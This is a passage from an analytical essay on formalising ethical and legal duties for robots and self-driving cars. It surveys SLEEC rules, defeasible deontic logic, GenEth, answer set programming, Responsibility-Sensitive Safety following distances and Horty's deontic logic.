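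The veil of ignorance takes better account of how many lives are at stake. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which a two-month lockdown would save ten lives. Someone who didn't know her place in the town would face a 1% chance of dying without the lockdown, or two months at home with it. Many people would choose the lockdown. If it would save only one person in 100,000, many would rather take the risk. This reasoning seems reasonable, but it weighs autonomy against physical needs according to the probabilities, which lexical priority was supposed to forbid.

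Rawls's own veil hides the probabilities as well. He argued that people who don't know the odds should choose the principles under which the worst position is least bad. Dying is worse than two months at home, so they would choose the lockdown even to save a single life. By the same reasoning, they would choose a speed limit of 10 km/h on every road. An engineer who builds a local veil therefore has to decide whether to hide the probabilities, and the robot's policy on lockdowns will depend on her decision.

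### The cost of working it out

A robot that could settle all of this might still take too long. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, examines how computing resources both enable and constrain ethical decisions. His thesis includes an article on the computational complexity of ethics, which concerns whether minds and machines can solve moral problems with a realistic amount of time and memory.

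Comparing options by tiers takes little computation. Each pair of options needs at most six comparisons of numbers, and if the ranking contains no cycles, a program can find the best of 1,000 options by going through the list once. Producing the list takes much more computation. If the robot can choose among ten acts at each step and plans ten steps ahead, it has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) possible plans, and checking them all at a million plans a second takes nearly three hours. The number of combinations of duties grows in the same way. Thirty duties that the robot can either keep or break give 2³⁰ (over a billion) combinations, though many of them will be impossible.

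To score each plan, the robot also has to predict its consequences. Exact prediction is NP-hard in general when the arrows of a causal graph carry probabilities. No known method avoids enormous running times on the worst cases as the graph grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Testing for reasonable rejection requires more computation, because the program has to compare every person's objections to each principle with everyone's objections to the alternatives.

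These figures describe the worst cases, and a good program doesn't examine every plan. It can discard a plan as soon as the first step turns out badly, and chess programs have long used similar shortcuts. People can't search ten billion plans either, but they can still act reasonably. The law takes into account how much time they had, as it did for the taxi driver who jumped out of his cab. The objection about computation therefore counts against a robot that must finish an exact calculation before it acts, but it doesn't show that robots can't act reasonably. Welsh's simple, approximate measure already partly avoids the need for exact calculation.

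Limiting the robot's job further reduces the computation it needs. A robot servant that considers only its household and nearby emergencies has far fewer plans to compare than one that considers the whole world. This fits Stenseke's advice to develop moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work. An engineer who followed this advice might start with what people expect of someone running an errand and add general principles only where those expectations don't settle what the robot should do.

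She would also have to decide what the robot does when it runs out of time. In the 2021 interview, Welsh discusses an autonomous car whose two passengers order it to turn in different directions. He says the car can't resolve the conflict without more information, and suggests that designers could have a robot do nothing when people disagree, or call a control centre. Neither works well for a car approaching a junction at speed, because it will keep moving whether or not it has decided where to go. The robot at the pond can deal with a shortage of time more easily, because nearly every good plan begins with going towards the child. It can set off at once and finish deliberating on the way.

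## Ranking duties by exceptions, priorities and learned judgements

An engineer who distrusts tiered utility can avoid scoring by writing into the rules beforehand which duty wins each clash. Suppose a care robot has duties to do what its user asks and to protect her privacy, and she asks it to open the curtains while she is naked. An engineer who has thought of this case can add an exception to the rule about requests. Other researchers keep the priorities in a separate list, learn them from ethicists' verdicts, or leave them to legislatures and courts.

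### Unless the user is undressed

In 2022, Townsend and colleagues described a procedure for writing exceptions of this kind. Philosophers, lawyers and people who know the robot's job start from general principles and a list of what the robot can do. They draft a rule, look for conflicts, and refine it until they find no more. The results are called SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The curtain example is theirs and is set in a nursing home. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. If she is undressed, it should leave them closed and tell her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

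A program needs an exact meaning for "unless". Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the word into classical logic and warn against a tempting mistake. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that Ana stays away if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add that Ana may join remotely from Rome without contradicting himself, so the original sentence only suggests that she stays away. Following the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they therefore read "*p* unless *q*" as ¬*q* → *p*, which leaves open what happens if *q* is true. The phrase "in which case" fills that gap, so "*p* unless *q*, in which case *r*" becomes

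(¬*q* → *p*) ∧ (*q* → *r*).

The curtain rule has one exception inside another. Applying the translation twice gives three lines, in which "open", "keepClosed" and "explain" stand for obligations:

- ask ∧ dressed → open
- ask ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keepClosed ∧ explain
- ask ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

The conditions exclude each other, so at most one line applies at a time. The robot never has to weigh the request against the user's privacy, because the people who wrote the rule have already done so.

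A nested exception applies only if all the earlier exceptions do. Suppose the experts later learn that bright light hurts users with migraines and add "unless she has a migraine, in which case it leaves them closed" to the end of the rule. In the translation, this exception applies only if the user is also undressed and highly distressed. If she has a migraine but is dressed, the first line still applies, and the robot opens the curtains.

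The experts could write a separate rule about migraines instead, but a dressed user with a migraine would trigger both rules, so the robot ought to open the curtains and ought to keep them closed. This isn't a contradiction in ordinary logic, because "open" and "keepClosed" are unrelated symbols in the translation. Troquard and colleagues mention tools that can find such conflicts before anyone installs the rules. The experts still have to decide how to resolve each conflict, and ten considerations that can each be present or absent combine in 1,024 ways.

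Computation is less of a problem. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so the worst cases may take an enormous amount of time. But once a robot has established whether its user is dressed and distressed, it only has to look up which line of the rule applies. Deciding how upset someone must be to count as highly distressed is harder. The reasonable person was supposed to provide that kind of judgement, which has to be made before the rule can be applied.

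### A list of which rule wins

A theory in defeasible deontic logic consists of facts, rules and a separate list, called the superiority relation, of which rule defeats which when two conflict. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows when its conditions are true, while the conclusion of a defeasible rule holds unless a stronger applicable rule opposes it. To deal with migraines, the engineer adds a rule that the curtains stay closed and ranks it above the rule about requests, without rewriting anything else.

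Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use this logic to govern a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is normally off limits, and a sign beside the grid changes colour. Four of their rules, in simplified notation, are:

- R2: cube ⇒ obligatory ¬inCentre
- R3: redSign ⇒ obligatory inCentre
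- R4: greenSign ⇒ permitted inCentre
- R10: cube ⇒ obligatory ¬inCentre, or failing that, obligatory exitCentre

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule. The superiority relation includes R4 > R2 and R4 > R10.

Suppose the sign is green. The program can derive that the cube may enter the centre as follows:

1. There is a cube, so R2 and R10 apply, and both support keeping it out of the centre.
2. The sign is green, so R4 applies and supports letting it in.
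3. R4 conflicts with R2 and R10, and the list ranks R4 above both of them.
4. No rule that applies is stronger than R4, so the cube is permitted to enter.

If the sign turns white, R4 no longer applies, and the program concludes that the centre is forbidden. In ordinary logic, learning a new fact never removes a conclusion, but here learning that the sign is green removes the prohibition. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. People reason similarly about a promise to meet for lunch, which settles what they should do until a call from their mother changes that.

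R10 also covers duties that arise after a breach, like the duty to sweep up the broken milk bottle. If the cube is already in the centre, the robot has a duty to move it to the nearest legal cell.

The list doesn't rank R2 against R3, and when the sign is red, one of them forbids entering the centre and the other requires it. The program then treats both entering and staying out as permitted, which triggers a further rule, R9, that forbids the arm to move the cube at all. The designers wanted this, because the sign turns red when the cube has broken the law, but the example still shows how an unranked conflict can stop a robot from acting.

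### What the cube experiment found

The arm in the experiment receives a camera image rather than the cube's position, and a learned world model predicts the result of each possible push. Small programs called probes read the cube's predicted position from the model's internal state, and the legal rules use that position as a fact. Waldner and colleagues tested each version of the planner in 400 runs, covering 50 variations of each of eight tasks. In every task, the arm had to push the cube to the opposite side of the grid.

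A version that ignored the law reached its goal in 99.8% of runs but kept the whole cube out of the forbidden centre in only about 11%. Another version penalised each breach by the equivalent of half a cell's width of progress. It reached the goal in 95.8% of runs and stayed out of the centre in about 45%. The most law-abiding version discarded any push it predicted would be illegal. It obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs and reached its goal in 66.2%. When it broke the law, it often failed to reach the goal because the sign then turned red and the robot froze.

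The robot broke the law in more than a third of its runs, mostly because of errors in perception. When it used the same rules and planner but was given the cube's true position, it obeyed the law in 93% of runs. The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, but the worst 1% of errors were at least 19 cm, more than the 13.3 cm width of a cell. Adding a 4 cm margin around the cube raised obedience from 64.7% to 88.7%. These figures support Welsh's view that representing the world is more critical than inference.

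Perception errors also produced duties that shouldn't have existed. In 68 of the 129 cases where R10 required the law-abiding robot to move the cube out of the centre, the cube wasn't there.

"Stay out of the centre cell" would be ambiguous even if the robot saw perfectly. It could refer to the middle of the cube or to every part of it, and it could apply throughout a push or only when the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs on each reading. The law-abiding robot obeyed R2 in 97.8% of runs when the rule covered only the middle of the cube at rest, and in 65.5% when it covered every part throughout the push. An engineer has to pick one reading, and a legislator who drafted the rule might never notice the choice. Waldner and colleagues suggest issuing each rule with the measurement its drafters intended.

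The rules affected what the robot tried to do. When it had the chance to move the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time if the sign forbade it and 53.5% if the sign permitted it. In one experiment, the researchers changed the law during the run, revoking the permission and ordering the robot to return the cube to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre when the law changed in 152 of 400 runs. It was out by the next step in 114 of these, and it got back to the starting cell in 329 of the 400. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each push.

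All this happened in a simulated world with one cube that couldn't rotate. The simulation also doesn't test whether the priorities are reasonable, because the researchers wrote the superiority relation themselves and nobody would dispute that a green sign outranks a general ban. An engineer could just as easily write "rescue > obedience" for the pond case, but that entry would give the wrong answer if the owner's order were to fetch an inhaler for someone having an asthma attack and the person in the water was only in mild difficulty. The engineer would have to split the rules into more specific ones and rank those. The longer list could handle more contexts, but someone would have to think of each one.

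### Weighing Ross's duties

W. D. Ross thought that the weight of a duty depends on the whole situation, which a fixed list of which duties override others can't easily reflect. *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (2019) combines Ross's theory with a multi-valued deontic logic and proposes a "Deontic Machine" to control or assess self-driving cars. Such a logic can give its own status to an act that one norm requires and another prohibits, so the conflict need not produce deontic explosion.

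Suppose a car must make way for an ambulance and can only do so by crossing a solid white line, which is prohibited. It isn't obvious what status crossing the line should have. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2020) describes three systems that Piotr Kulicki and Robert Trypuz introduced in 2016. The pessimistic system treats crossing the line as forbidden, the optimistic system treats it as obligatory, and the neutral system treats it as neither. Glavaničová and Pascucci propose a fourth system.

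A reasonable driver probably wouldn't apply any one of the three policies to every conflict. She would cross an empty lane to make way for an ambulance, but she wouldn't drive into a cyclist to do so. The policies seem more useful as a fallback for conflicts that remain after the machine has weighed the duties. To weigh them, it needs a way of comparing one duty with another, which Ross declined to give.

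In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe a program that takes ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and finds a principle that fits them all. One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist scores how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, and GenEth then subtracts the worse option's scores from those of the better one.

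If a driver keeps drifting out of her lane, for instance, taking over scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting her autonomy. Leaving her in control scores −1 and 1. The ethicists prefer taking over, so the scores for leaving her in control are subtracted from those for taking over, which gives differences of 2 and −2. The table gives the differences for five of the six driving cases.

| Situation | Better option | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
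| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver changes lane to avoid an object | leave her in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver drifts in and out of her lane | take over | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave her in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | take over | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Driver isn't braking for a person ahead | take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

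GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it counts every option as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer approves any of the choices that the ethicists rejected. If this also excludes a choice they approved, the program adds an alternative condition to let it back in. After the first four cases in the table, GenEth prefers one option to another if at least one of these conditions is true:

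- it is at least 1 point better at staying in lane
- it is at least 1 point better at preventing collision
- it is at most 1 point worse on lane and on autonomy, and at most 3 points worse on preventing harm

Anyone can read this principle, and the program can trace each condition back to the cases that produced it. GenEth can also detect when ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores. It then requires them to find another difference between the cases, such as a new duty or a finer scale.

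However, in the last row of the table, which GenEth hasn't yet seen, the principle would have the car let the driver run the person over. Leaving the driver in control is equal on lane, 2 points better on autonomy and 2 points worse on harm, so it meets the last condition, while taking over meets none. Adding the case to the training set corrects this, and the Andersons describe verdicts on untested cases as provisional. But a reasonable person wouldn't need that case to know what to do, and it is hard to tell how many more such gaps a principle has.

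### Whose intuitions

The Andersons rely on a consensus of ethicists. They admit that some areas may have no consensus, but they think one is likely in many areas where autonomous machines will work, since people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think machines shouldn't make the decision.

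Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), object that this makes the machine only as good as the ethicists' intuitions. They argue that an intuition isn't an argument and that irrelevant features of a situation can sway it. They add that professional ethicists do no better than other people, though they admit in a footnote that the review they cite is about whether ethicists live by their beliefs and doesn't test their intuitions directly. They also point out that a machine can't always refuse to decide, because doing nothing is a choice too.

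One proposal is to derive rules from principles. On this account, an action always has reasons, so it takes the form "if these reasons apply, do this". One principle is that a person must be able to believe that her reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. An ambulance driver who turns on his siren because he is late for a meeting fails this test, because if all ambulance drivers did that, the city would crack down and he could no longer get away with it.

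Another principle forbids interfering with other people's plans. Suppose you plan to cross the road if no cars are coming, and someone pulls you out of the path of a car you haven't seen. She hasn't interfered with your plan, because it didn't include crossing in front of a car. This principle also handles the old man at the top of the stairs better than strict priority for autonomy did. He was planning to walk down the stairs, not fall, so a care robot could probably grab him without interfering with his plan.

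The two methods disagree about a patient who refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable. In an earlier example, the Andersons assumed that a robot shouldn't report the refusal to a supervisor, because reporting it would violate his autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that the patient may dislike the report, but it doesn't stop him from doing anything he planned to do. Their principles favour reporting if it would do some good, but would require his informed consent if the report led to the loss of privileges he meant to use.

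They also argue that the Andersons can't weigh autonomy properly. If a company could benefit 10,000 people by having an innocent manager imprisoned, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh their gains, though −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. This would be a serious problem if GenEth added up its scores, but its conditions instead set a separate minimum for each duty. A condition can therefore rule out a severe violation of autonomy however many people benefit. Whether it does depends on the cases the ethicists supply.

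The objection about intuition is harder to answer, but Hooker and Kim also rely on judgement. The programmer has to decide how to describe the ambulance driver's reasons, even though Hooker and Kim say that their method calls on people only in matters of fact. Using the siren passes the test if the driver's reason is that he is late for a meeting with his boss, because few drivers will ever share that reason, but it fails if his reason is that he badly needs to be on time. Hooker and Kim sensibly require the most general description that is true to his reasoning, but nobody can look up which description that is.

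Human verdicts such as a jury's are part of the reasonable-person standard as well as evidence about it. The best defence of GenEth's method is therefore that it learns from human verdicts, and the obvious criticism is that it takes them from the wrong people. The Andersons doubt that ordinary people are the best judges of ethical dilemmas, but negligence law has relied on ordinary people's judgement since well before Vaughan v Menlove.

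### Rewriting the law

In an online experiment with millions of participants, most people thought a self-driving car should swerve to kill one person instead of five. Most also preferred to spare higher-status people over lower-status people, and fit people over overweight people. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier paper by the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright, treats such preferences as largely irrelevant to what the car should do. Following Kant, Wright distinguishes duties of right, which the state may enforce, from duties of ethics, which it may not. She wants machines to follow duties of right, because a machine that enforced contested ethical views would violate people's freedom.

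Duties in real law seem to conflict, although Kant wrote that a conflict of duties is inconceivable. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, gives the example of a law that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another that forbids stopping in front of military bases. The two laws conflict when someone puts a stop sign in front of a base. Wright reads Kant's remark as a demand on the law. It is wrong to enforce duties that nobody can fulfil together, so when duties conflict, a public authority has to revise one of them or rank them.

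This is why Wright rejects logics that merely stop a conflict from spreading. Suppose one statute requires courts to punish killers, another forbids them to punish minors, and a minor has killed someone. A logic that records both duties and blocks further inferences doesn't settle what the court should do. Sceptical reasoning doesn't either, because it accepts only conclusions that hold under every consistent way of applying the rules. She prefers credulous reasoning, which requires the court to choose one of the consistent alternatives.

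She implements this with answer set programming, a form of logic programming that finds every set of conclusions that the rules can justify. The two statutes become:

- punish a killer, unless the program concludes that she should not be punished
- do not punish a minor, unless the program concludes that she should be punished

The program guesses a set of conclusions and then checks it. If the guess is "punish", the exception to the rule about minors applies, so the program deletes that rule. The other rule remains and produces "punish", which matches the guess. The guess "do not punish" passes in the same way. A guess with no verdict fails because neither exception applies, so the rules produce both verdicts. The program therefore returns two answer sets.

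Whether the program reaches a verdict depends on how the exceptions are worded. If they were "unless she is a minor" and "unless she is a killer", both would apply to this defendant, and the program would reach no verdict. Wright adds labels that record which rule was overridden in each answer set, and a constraint that discards any set without a ruling.

Her second example is a shooting in self-defence. One rule forbids murder and another permits force against an attacker, so the program again returns two answer sets, one forbidding the shooting and one permitting it. Criminal law settled this conflict long ago, and Wright adds its answer to the murder rule as an explicit exception. The program then returns a single answer set that permits the shooting. She allows for further exceptions, such as necessity or insanity, when new cases arise.

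The finished rule resembles the one about the curtains, but its exception comes from a public authority rather than a group of experts. Wright's 2018 thesis calls answer set programming a workable engineering solution. But *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* expresses reservations about defeasible rules, because a separate ordering can hide conflicts that remain in the rules forever. It suggests that a logic of belief revision may be better because it would change the rules themselves and make each change explicit.

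Wright doesn't think it matters much which way the law decides such conflicts, provided that it respects basic rights and due process. She imagines five people illegally crossing a highway in front of a self-driving car that can avoid them only by killing a motorcyclist. If manufacturers must pay for deaths regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, because they would pay less for one death than for five. If victims who were at fault can't recover damages, manufacturers will program the car to drive on and kill the five. Wright thinks both laws are rightfully enforceable.

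Many people will find that hard to accept. It explains how two countries can have different traffic laws without either being unjust, but "whatever minimises the manufacturer's liability" is a strange description of a reasonable driver. The pond case raises another problem. In much of the common-law world, a stranger has no legal duty to rescue a drowning child, whereas Ann legally owns her robot. If legal duties come first, the robot may have to fetch the milk instead of rescuing the child. Legislatures could prevent this by requiring easy rescues, as some countries do, but until they did, the robot would need ethical principles beyond the law.

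### When two duties tie

The table compares the approaches on where their priorities come from and what happens when the priorities run out.

| Approach | Who supplies the priorities | How context changes them | What happens in a tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLEEC rules | the experts who write the exceptions | through the conditions in each rule | the robot can have both duties, with no order between them |
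| Defeasible deontic logic | whoever writes the superiority relation | by changing which rules apply | neither rule wins, unless another rule covers the tie |
| GenEth | ethicists, through their verdicts and scores | through the scores of each new case | the options count as equally good |
| Wright's answer sets | legislatures and courts | through exceptions that the law recognises | the program returns several answer sets, and an authority has to choose |

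Suppose two children are drowning at equal distances from the robot, and it can save only one. A reasonable person would swim to either of them. GenEth gives the same answer because the two options have the same scores, which makes them equally preferable. Separate SLEEC rules would require the robot to save each child without specifying which one to start with.

Defeasible deontic logic handles this case badly. If the engineer has recorded that saving one child rules out saving the other, the two duties conflict and neither outranks the other. The standard form of the logic is sceptical and accepts neither duty, so the robot doesn't have to save either child. A rule like R9 would then make it stand still. The pessimistic system that Kulicki and Trypuz described could be worse, since it might forbid both rescues because each prevents the other.

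Wright's program would find two answer sets, one for each child. She holds that where no law settles a conflict between legal duties, the agent may resolve it any way it chooses. That works at the pond if the engineer lets the robot pick an answer set itself instead of waiting for a court to decide.

The simplest way to fix all of these systems is to choose at random when duties tie, but a tie can also mean that nobody has ranked the duties yet. If an engineer forgets to rank rescue above obedience, the child and the milk tie just as the two children do, and a robot that chose at random would leave the child in the water half the time.

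## Reasonable care as a formula in automated driving

Some engineers who build self-driving cars have tried to do without a ranking of duties. They use speeds and distances to calculate the limits a careful driver would observe, and the car stays within them. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

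Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal model of safe driving that doesn't require absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent the cars around it from swerving into it, and it could only avoid that risk by staying off the road. Human drivers can't prepare for the worst that everyone else might do either, so they make reasonable assumptions, for example that the car in front may brake hard but won't stop instantly. RSS expresses such assumptions as numbers. Other cars may still hit a car that obeys its rules, but that car shouldn't cause an accident itself.

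There are five rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, do so.

Most of these are closer to standards than to rules, because someone still has to judge what counts as "reckless" or "careful". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replace that judgement with definitions meant to match how people understand the duty of care, let a car drive assertively enough not to block traffic, and allow engineers to prove that a car complies.

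### The safe following distance

For the first rule, the distance between two cars is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision in a particular worst case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone assumes it might. The rear car takes some time to respond and may even be speeding up during that time. It then brakes with at least a certain force until it stops. The smallest safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*h*

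or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *w* is the speed of the front car and *ρ* is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* while it responds and then brakes by at least *b*, and the front car brakes by at most *h*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *h* = 8 m/s². The table gives each term for two response times.

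| Term | What it measures | *ρ* = 1 s | *ρ* = 0.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *vρ* | distance the rear car covers while responding | 20 m | 10 m |
| ½*aρ*² | extra distance because it may be speeding up | 1 m | 0.25 m |
| (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* | its braking distance from the higher speed | 60.5 m | 55.1 m |
| *w*² / 2*h* | the front car's braking distance, subtracted | 25 m | 25 m |
| *d* | smallest safe distance | 56.5 m | 40.4 m |

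The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but this is enough to rule out an earlier collision. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*, and after that it must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again. They prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *h*. The rear car starts at a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the response either makes it safe again or stops the car in time.

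### Who is to blame

A driver who keeps a safe distance can lose it through no fault of her own when another car cuts in. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. What each car must do depends on which distance became unsafe last.

If two cars are in the same lane, the sideways distance between them is already unsafe. When the rear car gets too close, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last, so the rear car has to brake. If a car in the next lane is only 10 metres ahead and starts to move across, the lengthwise distance is already unsafe and the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so that car has to stop moving across. If a collision follows, the car that failed to respond properly is responsible. This gives "recklessly" in the second rule a meaning that a computer can check.

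Under the fifth rule, the other driver must brake or swerve to avoid a crash if she can do so without breaking her duties to the other cars around her, even if the crash would not be her fault. Similarly, a driver who has right of way at a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if she has enough distance.

### Choosing the parameters

Someone has to decide which response time to use. Halving it in the example, from one second to half a second, shortens the safe distance by about 16 metres, even though the road, the speeds and the law stay the same. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers on fast roads to leave a gap of at least two seconds, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. That gap is almost exactly the safe distance if the response time is half a second, but more than 16 metres too short if it is one second.

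The assumption about how hard the front car can brake matters as much. If it might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the one-second distance rises to 61.5 metres. If it might stop instantly, the distance is 81.5 metres, and drivers have to treat the traffic ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a cautious value makes driving too defensive and a bold one leaves out real dangers, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. The regulator would then trade risk against burden, as in Learned Hand's formula, but once for all drivers instead of case by case.

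The same numbers also determine who is to blame. Suppose a child runs into the road and the front driver brakes at 10 m/s², when the regulator has assumed a maximum of 8. The car behind had kept its distance of 56.5 metres and responded properly, but it still hits the front car. Under the definitions, the front driver is responsible for the collision because the front car must not brake harder than the assumed maximum in a dangerous situation, though a jury would be unlikely to agree.

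A robot's faster reactions also allow a choice of following distance. A car that responds in half a second could follow at 40 metres and be about as safe as a slower driver at 56, or it could keep the slower driver's distance and have 16 metres to spare. Both distances comply with the formula. A company that wants to fit more cars on the road will prefer the shorter distance, but a nervous passenger will want the extra room.

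### A logic of choices

The equations of RSS specify how a car should move, but it is hard to work out from them what the rules permit or require in combination. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas therefore translated some of the rules into dominance act utilitarianism, a deontic logic that the philosopher John Horty developed. They published a first version in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) and a revised one in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021).

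Horty's logic represents time as a tree, in which each path from the root is a complete possible future. An action rules out some of these futures. An agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every future the agent's action leaves open. Each future has a value. An action is optimal unless some other action is at least as good whatever everyone else does, and better in at least one case. The agent ought to see to it that something happens if every optimal action guarantees it.

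Suppose a car is behind a slower one and could overtake by using the oncoming lane. Every future in which it stays behind has a higher value than every future in which it risks a head-on crash, so it ought to stay behind. If it pulls out anyway, the worst futures are those in which it stays in the oncoming lane, so it ought to return to its own lane. This second duty follows from the values, without a separate rule for drivers who have broken the first. Standard deontic logic had trouble with this kind of duty in the case of Jones the surgeon.

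An action counts as worse than another only if it is no better in any circumstances, so this standard can excuse many actions. In an example with invented values, a lorry may pull out in front of the car.

| Action | Lorry pulls out | Lorry waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | 8 | 9 |
| Keep going | 0 | 9 |

Slowing down is never worse and sometimes much better, so the car ought to slow down. Now suppose keeping going is worth 10 if the lorry waits, because the passengers arrive slightly sooner. Each action is then better in one column, so both are optimal, and the car no longer has a duty to slow down. A reasonable driver would slow down with either set of values, since she would consider how bad the crash would be and how likely the lorry is to pull out, whereas the logic doesn't use probabilities.

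### Translating the rules

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider two translations of the rule against hitting the car in front. The first is that the car ought to see to it that there is no such collision. This is often too demanding, because no single action now can guarantee that there won't be a collision several minutes later. The second is that the car ought not to deliberately ensure a collision. This is achievable, but a driver who tailgates at high speed would also comply, because she doesn't ensure a collision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect a lower-level controller to keep the car safe, which seems to leave reasonable care to the controller.

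Right of way is harder. Their first attempt says that a car ought to ensure that either it doesn't enter the junction or everyone else has given way. If the car is skidding on a wet road and can't help entering, this implies that it ought to make everyone else give way, which is absurd. They replace this with a rule that if the car doesn't have right of way, it doesn't enter. However, in ordinary logic this is equivalent to "either the car has right of way or it doesn't enter", so the skidding car still seems to acquire a duty to obtain right of way. They also add a duty on the whole group of drivers to let somebody go first, since otherwise everyone could obey the rule by waiting forever.

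Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject as over-cautious a car that won't change lanes until the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated this as a duty not to wait for such a gap in the 2020 version of their work, and as a permission not to wait in the 2021 version. A driver who waits therefore violates the 2020 rule but not the 2021 one. The English sentence was vague enough to support both readings, but they had to choose one to write it in logic.

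They set aside the rules about limited visibility and avoidable accidents as "too vague for formalization". But the RSS paper defines an evasive manoeuvre in terms of motion, so their complaint applies more to the one-line wording than to the model behind it.

They also derive a consequence they call undesirable. An RSS car considers each other car separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. This keeps the calculation short and prevents the limits from contradicting each other, but it leaves out accidents between two other cars. Suppose you keep braking for no reason, the car behind you has to brake too, and a third car runs into it. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. So if RSS allows a car not to refrain from facilitating such an accident, it allows the car to facilitate it.

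The logic contributes less to this criticism than it seems to. The RSS paper has no rule about accidents between others, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat that gap as a permission. Their formula also describes a car that guarantees the accident, whereas pointless braking only makes one more likely. But they are right to criticize the driving that RSS allows. The front car may brake at any time, up to the assumed maximum, so under RSS the third driver alone would be responsible, though a court could well find that the first driver had been careless too.

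### Checking which duties a car has

A car can have an obligation without meeting it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program that checks whether a car's controller has a given obligation, which they think engineers should establish before they worry about compliance. The program represents the controller as a network of states, such as "on the highway" and "collision", with a weight on each move between states. It then works in three steps:

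1. For each action the car could take first, it calculates the best and worst value of any future that might follow. The value could be, for example, the shortest time to a collision at any point in that future.
2. It discards an action if another action's worst value is higher than this action's best value.
3. It checks whether the formula is true in every future that can follow the remaining actions. If so, the car has the obligation.

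When this was tested on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway, in nearly every state the car had no obligation to avoid collisions, although other drivers would expect it to have one. This is because an agent has only the duties it can guarantee to fulfil, and another driver could always hit the car.

They then added a second car to the model and removed most of the routes to a collision. When they weighted yielding heavily, the car gained an obligation not to collide at the next step. When they made courteous cruising the best option, the car lost its permission to leave the highway early, which an ambulance might need. When the weights favoured not yielding, the car gained permission to drive aggressively and lost the obligation not to collide at the next step.

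An engineer would want to know this before the car goes on the road and couldn't learn it by reading the weights. But the duties come from the weights, just as the safe distance comes from the response time and the braking figures. The program can show what a set of weights commits the car to. Someone still has to decide whether a careful driver would have those commitments.

### The careful and competent driver

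Lawmakers have mostly chosen a standard instead of a formula. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test, which requires it to be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must also publish a statement of safety principles to guide decisions on whether a vehicle passes. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains that the principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them.

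The wording is close to that of British criminal law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. This standard is higher than that of an average driver, who may be tired or distracted, as Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*. It doesn't require perfection either, which fits Tobia's finding that people place the reasonable between the average and the ideal.

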